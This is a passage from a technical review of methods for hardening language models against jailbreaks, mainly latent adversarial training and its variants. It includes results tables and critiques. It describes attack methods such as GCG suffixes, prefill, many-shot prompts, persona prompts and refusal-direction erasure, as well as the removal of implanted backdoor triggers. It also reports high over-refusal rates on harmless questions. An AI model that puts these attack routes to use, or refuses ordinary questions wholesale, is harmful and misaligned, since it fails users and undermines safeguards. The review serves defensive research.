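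Information about the user is harder to handle because an attacker can falsely claim to be a vet. PIA puts its personas in the user's message, where anyone can write anything, so invariance is easier to defend there than for a system message from the company that runs the service. Training on both kinds of message, with different targets, could teach the model this distinction.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* identifies a further weakness of consistency training. The method copies the model's behaviour on plain prompts, including any faults, so a model that answers a harmful request when asked directly will learn to answer it in every wrapper too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by filtering out prompts that the model had not refused, which requires a reliable judge of the plain replies. They also warn that a model trained to ignore irrelevant text might start to ignore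 relevant text as well. Their helpfulness tests would not have detected this, because they counted refusals without checking the quality of the answers.

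## Latent adversarial training

Fine-tuning on transcripts, personas or wrappers works best in the kinds of context that developers thought to include. Latent adversarial training (LAT) needs no such contexts. It takes a plain harmful request, perturbs the activations in the model's hidden ("latent") layers until a harmful answer becomes likely, and then trains the model to refuse in that perturbed state.

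### Why perturb activations instead of writing prompts

Developers cannot try every possible prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue that failures may be easier to find among activations, because a model compresses its input into more abstract features. Very different prompts may therefore produce similar activations. In support of this, Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of attack all shifted activations towards the harmless side of the refusal direction. If many-shot and persona prompts both weaken the same internal signal of harm, a model that has learned to refuse even when the signal is weak should resist both, along with new prompts that have the same effect.

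Activations also suit automated search because they vary continuously. A developer can therefore calculate which small change would most increase the probability of a harmful answer. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a search over text has to try replacing whole tokens.

However, Casper and colleagues point out that some activations don't correspond to any real input. They see this as useful, because it lets the training reach beyond the failures that developers already know about. But it also means that the model may learn to refuse in states that never occur, which could change its behaviour on real inputs. Casper and colleagues use the perturbation only as a stand-in for prompts that no one has foreseen, and don't assume that a real attacker can edit the activations.

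### The algorithm

Latent adversarial training splits the network at a chosen layer into two parts, with $f_\theta$ being everything up to that layer and $g_\theta$ everything after it. For a harmful prompt $x$, the first part produces $\mathbf{h} = f_\theta(x)$, one activation vector per token. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Run the prompt through $f_\theta$ to get $\mathbf{h}$.
2. Add a perturbation $\delta$ and let $g_\theta$ continue from $\mathbf{h} + \delta$. Calculate how likely the harmful answer has become.
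3. Move $\delta$ a small step in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely. If $\delta$ is now longer than a fixed limit $\epsilon$, shorten it to length $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times without changing the weights.
5. Keep $\delta$ fixed and update the weights $\theta$ to make a refusal more likely from $\mathbf{h} + \delta$.
6. Train on some ordinary conversations with no perturbation, then take new prompts and start again.

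Steps 2 to 4 are called projected gradient descent. The projection is the shortening in step 3,

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 5$, for example, a perturbation of $(6, 8)$ has length 10 and becomes $(3, 4)$.

Casper and colleagues write the whole procedure as one objective:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

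Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the desired reply $y_i$. The inner maximization searches for the perturbation that most increases this loss, and the outer minimization trains the model to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

The limit $\epsilon$ is necessary because a large enough perturbation could turn the activations for a bomb request into those for a cake recipe request. A model that learned to refuse in that state would also refuse the recipe request. Casper and colleagues also keep each perturbed activation within the range of values that occur in the current batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant states.

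### Untargeted and targeted LAT

The objective above is untargeted, meaning that the search only pushes the model away from the right reply. A perturbation that makes the model produce gibberish satisfies it as well as one that makes the model comply. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version, in which the search pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer. Given a refusal $y_{\text{safe}}$ and a harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$ to the same request, the search minimises

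$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(y_{\text{harm}} \mid \mathbf{h} + \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y_{\text{safe}} \mid \mathbf{h} + \delta)\big).$$

The weight update then minimises the same expression with the two replies swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y_{\text{safe}} \mid \mathbf{h} + \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y_{\text{harm}} \mid \mathbf{h} + \delta)\big).$$

A third loss, computed on ordinary conversations, can be either the usual fine-tuning loss on good replies or a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those it made before training. Sheshadri and colleagues used the fine-tuning loss for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for Llama 3, and generally got better performance from the KL penalty.

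Untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance than targeted LAT and stopped most attacks about as well or slightly worse. It did much worse against prefill attacks and GCG's adversarial suffixes. Both attacks try to produce a particular opening, so a model may need training to resist compliance as well as to avoid confusion.

Both teams chose which layers to perturb by trial and error. Casper and colleagues perturbed a single layer and found that a relatively early one worked best in transformers. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from four layers spaced through the network. In their jailbreak experiments, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit, and the search adjusted all four perturbations together. They perturbed only the prompt tokens, because the search and the weight update use different replies.

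### Robustness within a radius

This one-dimensional example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal score for harm is above 0. A harmful request scores 4, so the refusal margin is 4. With $\epsilon = 6$, the search can push the score down to −2, where the model complies. Training has to raise the margin above 6, say to 7, before every perturbation of that size fails.

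A context that lowers the score by 5 would have worked on the original model. On the trained model it leaves the score at 2, so the model refuses even though its training didn't include that context. But a context that lowers the score by 8 leaves it at −1, and the attack still succeeds.

Training can also widen the margin by lowering the threshold for refusal, as in the earlier example of moving the boundary, but the model then refuses some harmless questions. Training on the ordinary conversations in step 6 makes this less likely only if some of them lie close to the boundary.

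At best, LAT therefore makes the model refuse requests like those in its training data as long as the context moves their activations by no more than $\epsilon$ at the perturbed layers. Even this isn't guaranteed, because activations have thousands of dimensions for every token and a short series of gradient steps may miss the worst perturbation. The weights are updated only against the perturbations those steps find.

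The fixed radius matters particularly for many-shot prompts because each increase in the number of shots moved the activation further in the SafeEnd study. If that continues, a larger radius would raise the number of shots an attack needs without preventing the attack, much as training that raised the intercept of the power law only delayed failure.

### Results from 2024

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on failures they had kept out of the training. They compared it with standard adversarial training, which perturbs the input, on the best trade-offs each method achieved between robustness and accuracy on ordinary data. In image classification, LAT improved these trade-offs by 68% more against 18 kinds of attack absent from training. In a text classification test with human-written attacks, its advantage was only 1.1%.

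The researchers also planted trojans, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. In a language model, some settings of both LAT and adversarial training strengthened the trojan. So perturbing activations does not guarantee better behaviour in contexts absent from training.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied targeted LAT to jailbreaks in Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both now old and small models. They trained on single harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and on ordinary chat data. They combined LAT with embedding-space attacks, which perturb the vectors representing the input tokens before the first layer. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama 3, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training in the table uses the same kind of loss without any perturbation.

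| Attack | Original | Refusal training | Embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the request) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefill | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (an earlier token search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The many-shot evaluation tests a held-out shift, since the training data contained no example dialogues. But the result is weaker evidence for LAT, because refusal training without perturbations accounts for four fifths of the reduction, and the rest could come from either LAT or the embedding-space attacks. On Llama 2, embedding-space attacks without LAT had already reduced the many-shot attack success rate from 20.8% to zero. The evaluation also gives only one rate per model, so we can't tell whether the attack would succeed again with more shots.

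The results for the PAIR attack are clearer evidence that the perturbations helped. Refusal training without them made Llama 3 more vulnerable to PAIR, while refusal training with them cut the attack's success by almost two thirds.

StrongREJECT's judge rated 20.8% of the many-shot attacks on the original Llama 2 successful, while HarmBench's judge rated 94.9% successful. After reading the replies, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases even the stricter StrongREJECT judge was wrong about most of the attacks it rated successful. The ranking of the methods was similar under both judges.

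A major part of LAT's appeal was that it needed relatively little computation. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with R2D2, which runs a GCG search for adversarial suffixes during training. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes through the network as refusal training, while refusal training with LAT took 9 times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT. On Llama 2, LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

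The measured losses in ability were small. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed. Llama 2 lost more on MT-Bench, falling from 0.633 to 0.586. To test for over-refusal, the researchers had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones. Llama 3 complied with 99.8% of these, compared with 100% before training. However, a later test with harder questions found a large over-refusal problem.

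The researchers could still get a harmful answer out of the trained Llama 3 by presenting the request as a school history question. None of the six attacks used a multi-turn conversation, though people later attacked LAT-trained models that way. The method was also difficult to tune because results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and training was unstable without the ordinary data.

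### Removing a hidden trigger

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a pure context shift. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which other researchers had implanted a backdoor, so that a particular phrase made each model answer harmful requests. The phrase changes only the context, and the training data did not have to include it. A reward model trained to tell safe replies from unsafe ones scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

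One model's average score with the phrase present was −12.9 before training. DPO on ordinary examples of harmful and harmless replies raised it only to −8.7, whereas DPO with LAT raised it to 2.7. LAT also removed most or all of the unsafe behaviour in the other four models, and scores without the phrase did not clearly fall.

This result conflicts with Casper and colleagues' finding that LAT could strengthen a trojan. The targeted search may explain the difference, since it looks for the harmful behaviour itself, but the experiments also used different models, data and losses. A fixed phrase is a much simpler context than a long conversation, and the displacement it causes may be easier for a search to reproduce.

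### What LAT does to the refusal direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected LAT to make refusal harder to disable by spreading it over many directions, so that no change along a single direction would remove it. They found something different when they compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with embedding-space attacks, and one trained with LAT using Casper and colleagues' code, with perturbations at the fourth layer.

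For each version, they recorded the layer 14 activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and took the difference within each harmful-harmless pair. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to these differences. Like PCA, SVD finds the directions that account for most of the variation. They also calculated each version's refusal direction with Arditi and colleagues' method, erased it from the activations, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. All the figures below are percentages.

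| Measure | Original | Embedding attacks | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the first component | 49.4 | 43.8 | 54 |
| Variation in the second component | 4.8 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Requests refused after erasing the model's own refusal direction | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |

With LAT, two directions account for about three quarters of the difference between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with just over half in the original model. The first direction's share grew by less than 5 percentage points, while the second's quadrupled. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better, but their figures fit a two-dimensional description more closely.

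The LAT version did worst when the researchers erased its own refusal direction. The paper calls it notably worse than the original, but the 95% confidence intervals, 13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%, overlap. LAT brought no improvement in this experiment, while training with embedding-space attacks nearly doubled the refusal rate.

The LAT version resisted better when Abbas and colleagues erased a direction taken from the original model, which is like replaying an old attack. It failed the harder test, in which they erased its own direction, which resembles an adaptive attack. The direction taken from the LAT version was also the most effective against all three models, which suggests that LAT had made the signal for refusal cleaner but had not given the model a second way to refuse.

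Erasing a direction requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user can't do it. But a prompt that suppressed the same signal would have a similar effect. The study covers only one model and one form of untargeted LAT, so the result may not hold for the targeted version.

### Searching for many perturbations at once

Each targeted search finds one perturbation that produces one kind of harmful reply, usually direct compliance. Real jailbreaks can also lead a model to answer in character, in code or in another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that this narrow training limits what the model learns. Their version of LAT uses no target reply and searches for 64 perturbations at once.

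Each perturbation is a vector $v_k$ of length 1. The method multiplies it by a strength $\lambda$ and adds it to every token's activation at layer 10. The researchers then measure how much this changes the activations at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful prompts. The 64 average changes form the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{C}$, and ten steps of gradient ascent adjust the vectors to maximise

$$\lVert\mathbf{C}\rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i,$$

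the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$. It grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Take two changes with lengths 3 and 4. If they point the same way, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. If they are at right angles, it is $3 + 4 = 7$. Averaging over prompts also favours vectors that have the same effect on every request.

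This objective has no term for harm. It works because the model starts from a refusal, so a large and consistent change tends to produce something other than a refusal. In one run with 64 random vectors, 17% of the replies passed the researchers' threshold for harm. That share rose to 72% after two steps of the search and then stayed between 62% and 72%, so about a third of the replies were still not clearly harmful. Different vectors led to role-play, code, other languages or plain compliance.

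The weight update then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all the vectors and to keep its replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones under the same vectors. Sheshadri and colleagues, by contrast, did not perturb their ordinary data, so their model was never trained to answer harmless questions under perturbation.

Chen, Wang and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT on seven attacks. StrongREJECT's judge scored each reply for harm, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Each table cell gives the average harm score over the seven attacks, the percentage of harmless OR-Bench questions refused, and the average accuracy on three tests of general ability.

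| Model | Original | Targeted LAT | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 / 5.6 / 79.4 | 10.2 / 21.5 / 75.1 | 4.1 / 12.5 / 76.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 / 10.0 / 63.9 | 6.6 / 38.4 / 61.9 | 4.2 / 19.5 / 63.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 / 1.2 / 58.1 | 12.7 / 4.7 / 56.8 | 5.3 / 4.2 / 57.3 |

In these tests, targeted LAT made Llama refuse 38.4% of harmless questions, almost four times as many as before. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured almost no over-refusal in the same model. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the newer study used its own training data and updated only a small set of added weights. OR-Bench is also a harder test than harmless requests that only share a style with harmful ones, since its questions lie close to the boundary of what a model should refuse.

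The biggest difference between the two methods was on CodeChameleon, an attack that disguises a request as a coding task. Targeted LAT lowered Qwen's harm score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the target-free version lowered it to 6.3. The results on Llama and Mistral were similar. This fits the argument about narrow practice, since some of the 64 vectors led the model to answer in code.

An ablation on Qwen supports the argument less firmly. The researchers generated 512 vectors and found that training on the 64 most dissimilar ones worked as well as training on all of them, and that both worked better than training on a single targeted perturbation. They conclude that diversity matters more than number. But going from one perturbation to 64 changes both number and diversity, and they did not test 64 similar vectors.

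The lower over-refusal may also have little to do with diversity. The target-free method's training data included 1,000 harmless questions from OR-Bench, the benchmark used for the test, though the test questions were different. Training on OR-Bench questions and practicing on harmless prompts under perturbation could together account for much of the improvement over targeted LAT.

Searching for 64 vectors together took 0.012 seconds per perturbation, compared with 0.85 for targeted LAT, but it needs about 64 times as much memory for activations. None of the seven attacks is a many-shot prompt or a multi-turn conversation. The one named FewShot gives its examples to the model that writes the attack, not to the model under attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all LAT, explores only straight lines near the starting activation because it adds a vector, while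 real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated paths.

### Comparison with a sparse autoencoder

LAT trains a model to tolerate shifts in its activations. A developer could instead measure the shift that jailbreaks cause and reverse it while the model runs. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CC-Delta, which it compares with LAT and other methods.

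A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. CC-Delta compares the features of a harmful request on its own and inside a jailbreak, using only the tokens that the two prompts share. It selects the features that change consistently and adds their average change back when the model is in use. For fixed settings, this amounts to adding one vector at one layer, so it adds almost no computation.

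The selected features support the idea that jailbreaks hide a signal. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 25 of the highest-ranked features were weaker inside the jailbreaks than outside, and only six were active in any training jailbreak. It is less clear what the features represent, since automatic descriptions link some of them to musicians or soft drinks.

The tests used 12 jailbreaks, five of which were used in building CC-Delta. Each cell below lists scores for safety (100 minus the average harm score), IFEval (which tests whether a model follows precise instructions) and MMLU. The settings for CC-Delta are the safest ones that lowered no measure of usefulness by more than 10 points.

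| Model | Original | CC-Delta | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 65.7 / 56.8 | 63.3 / 56.4 / 55.8 | 91.3 / 44.6 / 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 81.1 / 72.3 | 70.5 / 71.9 / 69.6 | 99.3 / 25.7 / 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.5 / 68.2 | 74.1 / 77.7 / 67.4 | 99.8 / 17.4 / 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 80.2 / 74.3 | 70.4 / 72.8 / 73.7 | 79.5 / 76.5 / 72.7 |

LAT made every model much safer, but it severely damaged Llama's ability to follow instructions. It did little damage to Qwen, where it beat CC-Delta on both safety and IFEval. Testing only on MMLU would have missed most of the damage, since Gemma-2-9B lost fewer than 2 points on MMLU but 55 on IFEval. Assogba and colleagues also rated the fluency of replies to harmful requests. Llama's fluency score dropped from 99.8 to 31.6, so part of its high safety score probably comes from incoherent replies rather than refusals.

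The comparison favors CC-Delta because its strength can be adjusted after training. On Llama, according to the paper, it could match LAT's safety while preserving much more usefulness, but at its strongest setting it reduced usefulness about as much as LAT did. The researchers trained LAT with a single set of parameters, so the results show one point on its trade-off between safety and usefulness, not the best it can do. LAT also had different training data, and about twice as much of it.

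Assogba and colleagues say they followed the original LAT procedure, but the training objective they print has no term for ordinary conversations. If their training did omit such conversations, that would help explain why Llama lost so much ability here and so little in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests.

The size of the perturbation may be another cause. Assogba and colleagues limited its length to 6 for all four models, with 16 search steps for each attack. But the usual size of the activations varies between models, so a perturbation of length 6 may affect some more than others. Chen, Wang and colleagues set their strength $\lambda$ to 15 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama and Mistral. If that tenfold gap reflects the size of the activations, a perturbation that is mild for Qwen would be severe for Llama, which matches the pattern in the table.

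Training with too large a perturbation can also make a model less robust. When Chen, Wang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on Qwen from 5 to 15, the trained model became much more robust. Beyond 15, it became slightly less robust and refused more harmless questions. A developer therefore can't cover longer contexts just by increasing the radius. Reporting $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the activations' typical norm would make settings comparable between models. Measuring how far a 100-shot prompt shifts the activations, in the same units, would show whether that shift falls within the radius.

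## Choosing the direction of the perturbation

Most of the extra compute in latent adversarial training (LAT) goes into searching for the most damaging perturbation. But researchers already know one direction whose removal makes a model comply, and another along which persona prompts shift its activations. A developer can skip the search and perturb the activations along a known direction at every training step. This takes much less compute, but it trains the model to resist only the perturbation the developer chose.

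### Removing the refusal direction during training

Yu and colleagues developed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) in 2024. At each layer, they estimate the refusal feature from the activations of the last token in harmful and harmless requests:

$$\mathbf{r} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The averages come from 32 requests of each kind, and the researchers recompute them every four training steps. A one-time estimate would go out of date as the weights changed, and the model could then rely on a slightly different direction that the training did not perturb.

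To study a model without training it, they replace the activation's component along this direction with the average for harmless requests:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. Setting the component to zero would be simpler. But in Llama 3 the harmless requests are not centred near zero along this direction, so zero would be an unusual state that could damage the model's output.

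Training uses a step that takes less computation, $\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{r}$. Suppose harmful requests average 8 along the direction and harmless ones average 3. Subtracting the difference of 5 moves a typical harmful request from 8 to 3, so it looks harmless by this measure. A request that starts at 6 ends at 1, whereas the first formula would move both requests to 3.

ReFAT applies the subtraction to harmful requests half the time, in the last half or three quarters of the layers, and trains the model to refuse with or without it. It never perturbs harmless requests. The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 harmless XSTest questions that sound harmful. No training sequence exceeds 512 tokens, so the training includes no long conversations or many-shot prompts.

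### How close this comes to the worst case

Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal feature approximates the worst perturbation a search could find. They ranked the feature against 99 random vectors of the same length by how much each changed the likelihood of a refusal relative to a harmful answer. Refusal features from the last few layers ranked near the top.

This shows that the refusal feature is better than a random direction, but that is a weak test because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no component along any particular direction that matters. A fair test would compare the feature with the perturbation of the same length that LAT's own search finds. The printed formula for the paper's safety score also seems to contain an error, since it divides one log-probability by another, and that ratio falls as a refusal becomes more likely. The experiment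 described earlier, in which restoring the feature made successful attacks fail, is better evidence for the method.

### Results and savings

The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first number in each cell is an average over four attacks on the prompt: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves a written template) and a set of human-written jailbreaks. The second is the rate when the researchers remove the refusal feature directly. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

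| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 / 53.3 | 70.9 / 85.6 | 34.8 / 92.8 | – |
| Refusal training | 16.5 / 50.8 | 41.6 / 70.0 | 26.5 / 44.2 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 12.4 / 43.9 | 27.2 / 44.6 | – | 2,566 / 6 |
| Embedding attacks | 9.2 / 36.5 | 27.0 / 67.2 | 12.0 / 64.4 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 9.0 / 45.0 | – | – | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8 / 10.4 | 18.4 / 21.1 | 9.2 / 18.8 | 1.5 / 1 |

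ReFAT has the lowest average on all three models, though its lead over LAT on Llama is small. LAT did better against GCG (9.1% compared with 13.3%), and ReFAT did better against PAIR (11.5% compared with 20.7%). The comparison used a LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, so the training data also differed.

The paper reports that R2D2 uses 1,700 times as much compute as ReFAT, but this ratio counts only forward passes. When backward passes are included, R2D2 uses about 1,000 times as much compute as ReFAT, and LAT uses about 9 times as much.

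ReFAT's clearest advantage is against attacks that remove the refusal feature, which is the perturbation used in its training. With the feature removed, the trained Llama still declined to give an algorithm for cracking passwords, so it must have detected the harm in some other way. LAT hardly helped, lowering the rate only from 53.3% to 45.0%. Abbas and colleagues had found a similar weakness in untargeted LAT on Llama 2, and this result suggests that targeted LAT shares it.

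Some of the attacks that still worked against ReFAT made the model answer in Italian or in a colloquial English dialect. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because they computed the refusal feature from standard English instructions. If so, the model learned to refuse without that one signal of harm, but only for text similar to those instructions.

### Masking the feature and correcting over-refusal

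Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, object that ReFAT treats every dimension of the refusal feature as equally important. Their method, LATPC, pairs 128 harmful requests with 128 harmless ones and subtracts the activations within each pair. It then keeps the 30% of dimensions in which this difference varies least between pairs. During training, it subtracts only those dimensions of the average difference, at 0.6 of their full size:

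$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - 0.6\,(\mathbf{m} \odot \mathbf{r}),$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ contains a 1 for each dimension the method keeps and a 0 for every other, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.

A weakness of choosing dimensions by low variance is that it can select ones in which harmful and harmless requests hardly differ. Removing those does nothing. In a test of different mask sizes, robustness kept improving until the mask covered about 80% of the dimensions, which is weak support for the idea that a small subset accounts for most of the effect.

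The second part of LATPC operates after training, while the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is "pseudo-harmful", meaning harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. If the probability exceeds a low threshold $P_0$, the method moves the activation just far enough to bring it down to $P_0$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\text{logit}(P_0) - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

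Here $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and bias. For example, a score of 3 means a probability of 95%. For the probability to fall to 1%, the score has to fall to −4.6, so if $\mathbf{w}$ has length 2, the activation moves 3.8 units.

The table shows results in percent for Llama-3-8B. The template attack combines a fixed prompt with a random search for tokens. The last column gives the share of 130 harmless OR-Bench requests that the model refused.

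| Training | PAIR | Template attack | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Untargeted LAT | 39.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 11.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 23.9 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 17.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

LATPC looks like the best compromise, but most of its success against the template attack comes from the calibration step, which was meant only to reduce over-refusal. Without calibration, the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time. On Mistral-7B, calibration instead raised attack success from 10.7% to 26.4%. Yi and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless and pseudo-harmful requests but not on harmful ones, so it never learned to leave the activations of harmful requests unchanged. It may shift those too, and the effect may depend on the model.

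The masked training made the models refuse many harmless requests. Without calibration, Llama refused 52.3% of them and Mistral refused 83.1%. With calibration, the rates were 36.2% and 45.0%, although the main results give 26.2% for the same Llama model. The template attack still succeeded 63% of the time on AdvBench requests, down from 76% before training.

These experiments also cast doubt on how reliably ReFAT works. In its original tests on Mistral-7B, ReFAT cut PAIR's success rate from 69.7% to 21.8%. When Yi and colleagues trained the same model with ReFAT, the rate fell only from 85.5% to 72.3%. They used a different judge and slightly different data, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap. ReFAT also seems to cause more over-refusal on OR-Bench than in the original tests, where Llama answered nearly all the harmless XSTest questions.

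### Training on personality statements

A developer can also influence the direction of the perturbation through the training data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, May 2026) keeps LAT's search but replaces harmful requests with short statements about personality. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (July 2026) continues this work, shares four of the first paper's five authors, and shortens the method's name to LPA.

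The model reads a statement such as "I insult people" and has to reply "I do not agree with this statement". The search perturbs its activations to make it agree, and the weight update trains it to disagree despite the perturbation. The May version used 45 positive statements, about traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 21 negative ones, about malice, flattery and making things up. The July version trains only on negative statements. The researchers hope in both versions that a model which firmly rejects bad traits will also refuse harmful requests, though none of the statements mention such requests.

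The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench in percent. The Llama results come from the May paper and the Mistral results from the July paper. TAP, like PAIR, has another model rewrite the request, but TAP explores several branches of rewrites.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B: none / LAT / LPA | Llama-2-7B: none / LAT / LPA | Mistral-7B: none / LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 / 0 / 5 | 3 / 0 / 3 | 79 / 33 |
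| GCG | 27 / 0 / 0 | 40 / 0 / 34 | 78 / 3 |
| AutoDAN | 12 / 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 / 6 | 81 / 1 |
| AutoPrompt | 18 / 0 / 0 | 17 / 0 / 12 | 74 / 1 |
| PAIR | 25 / 2 / 3 | 15 / 0 / 11 | 73 / 25 |
| TAP | 26 / 6 / 6 | 21 / 1 / 20 | 68 / 17 |

On Llama 3, LPA nearly matched LAT without training on any harmful requests, but on Llama 2 it had very little effect. A second version, trained to lower attack success at the expense of ability, cut GCG's success on Llama 2 to 16%, but the share of harmless HarmBench requests that the model answered also fell, from 78% to 60%. On Qwen3-8B, the main model in the July paper, attack success dropped to nearly zero on all six tests.

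In the Mistral column, plain harmful requests worked 33% of the time after training, but the same kind of request with a GCG suffix worked only 3% of the time. This is odd because the researchers ran GCG against the trained model itself, so a suffix should have helped the attacker or at worst made little difference. Perhaps LPA teaches the model to refuse strange text, or makes its replies to such text incoherent, but neither would help much against a fluent conversation.

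The May paper claims that LPA uses more than 1,000 times fewer examples than LAT, and the July paper claims about 75 times fewer. The figures differ because the July paper counts only LAT's harmful prompts, about 4,900 compared with LPA's 66 statements, while the May paper also counts the roughly 165,000 harmless prompts that LAT used to preserve general ability. Both comparisons leave out the safety training that the models had before LPA. The result on Mistral, which was much less safe to begin with, suggests that LPA needs only a little of that training.

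LPA also preserved ability better than LAT in these tests. Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 73.7% after LPA and to 45.8% after LAT. But the LAT baseline may have been poor. The LAT version of Llama 2 in the May paper scores 0.189 on MT-Bench, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues reported 0.586 for theirs. The May paper also says that LPA reduced ability by at most 0.9%, but in its table Llama 3 drops from 0.794 to 0.734 on MT-Bench.

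Over-refusal is a bigger problem. Le and colleagues report that LPA refused 97.3% of 1,000 harmless but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts and LAT refused 99.6%, and they describe this as better calibration. Either model would be useless for such questions. The paper also reports that LPA cut unsafe answers across six other sets of harmful requests from 6.9% to 2.6%, but a model that refuses nearly everything sensitive would do well on those too. LPA does better in the July version, refusing 66% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 53% before training and 99% for LAT.

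### What the personality traits contribute

To check whether the traits matter, Le and colleagues reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with bad statements and disagree with good ones. TAP's success rate against Llama 3 rose to 38%, from 26% for the untrained model, whereas ordinary LPA lowered it to 6%. They conclude that the traits, and not just the training procedure, produce the robustness.

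*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* reports ablations in which training on reversed answers, randomly shuffled answers or irrelevant traits, such as an interest in art, could also eventually lower attack success, but the models lost much of their ability. Among versions with attack success of 5% or less, the one trained on negative statements kept at least 19% more of its general knowledge score than any other. The choice of traits therefore seems to reduce the damage to ability, but it isn't necessary for lowering attack success.

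The model may also be learning to disagree or refuse in general. Every correct reply in the July version is a disagreement, and the system prompt used in training lets the model refuse to answer. Removing that permission made little difference, leaving attack success on direct requests at 4%. A useful control would pair false statements of fact, such as "Paris is in Spain", with the same disagreement. If that worked equally well, personality would have little to do with the result.

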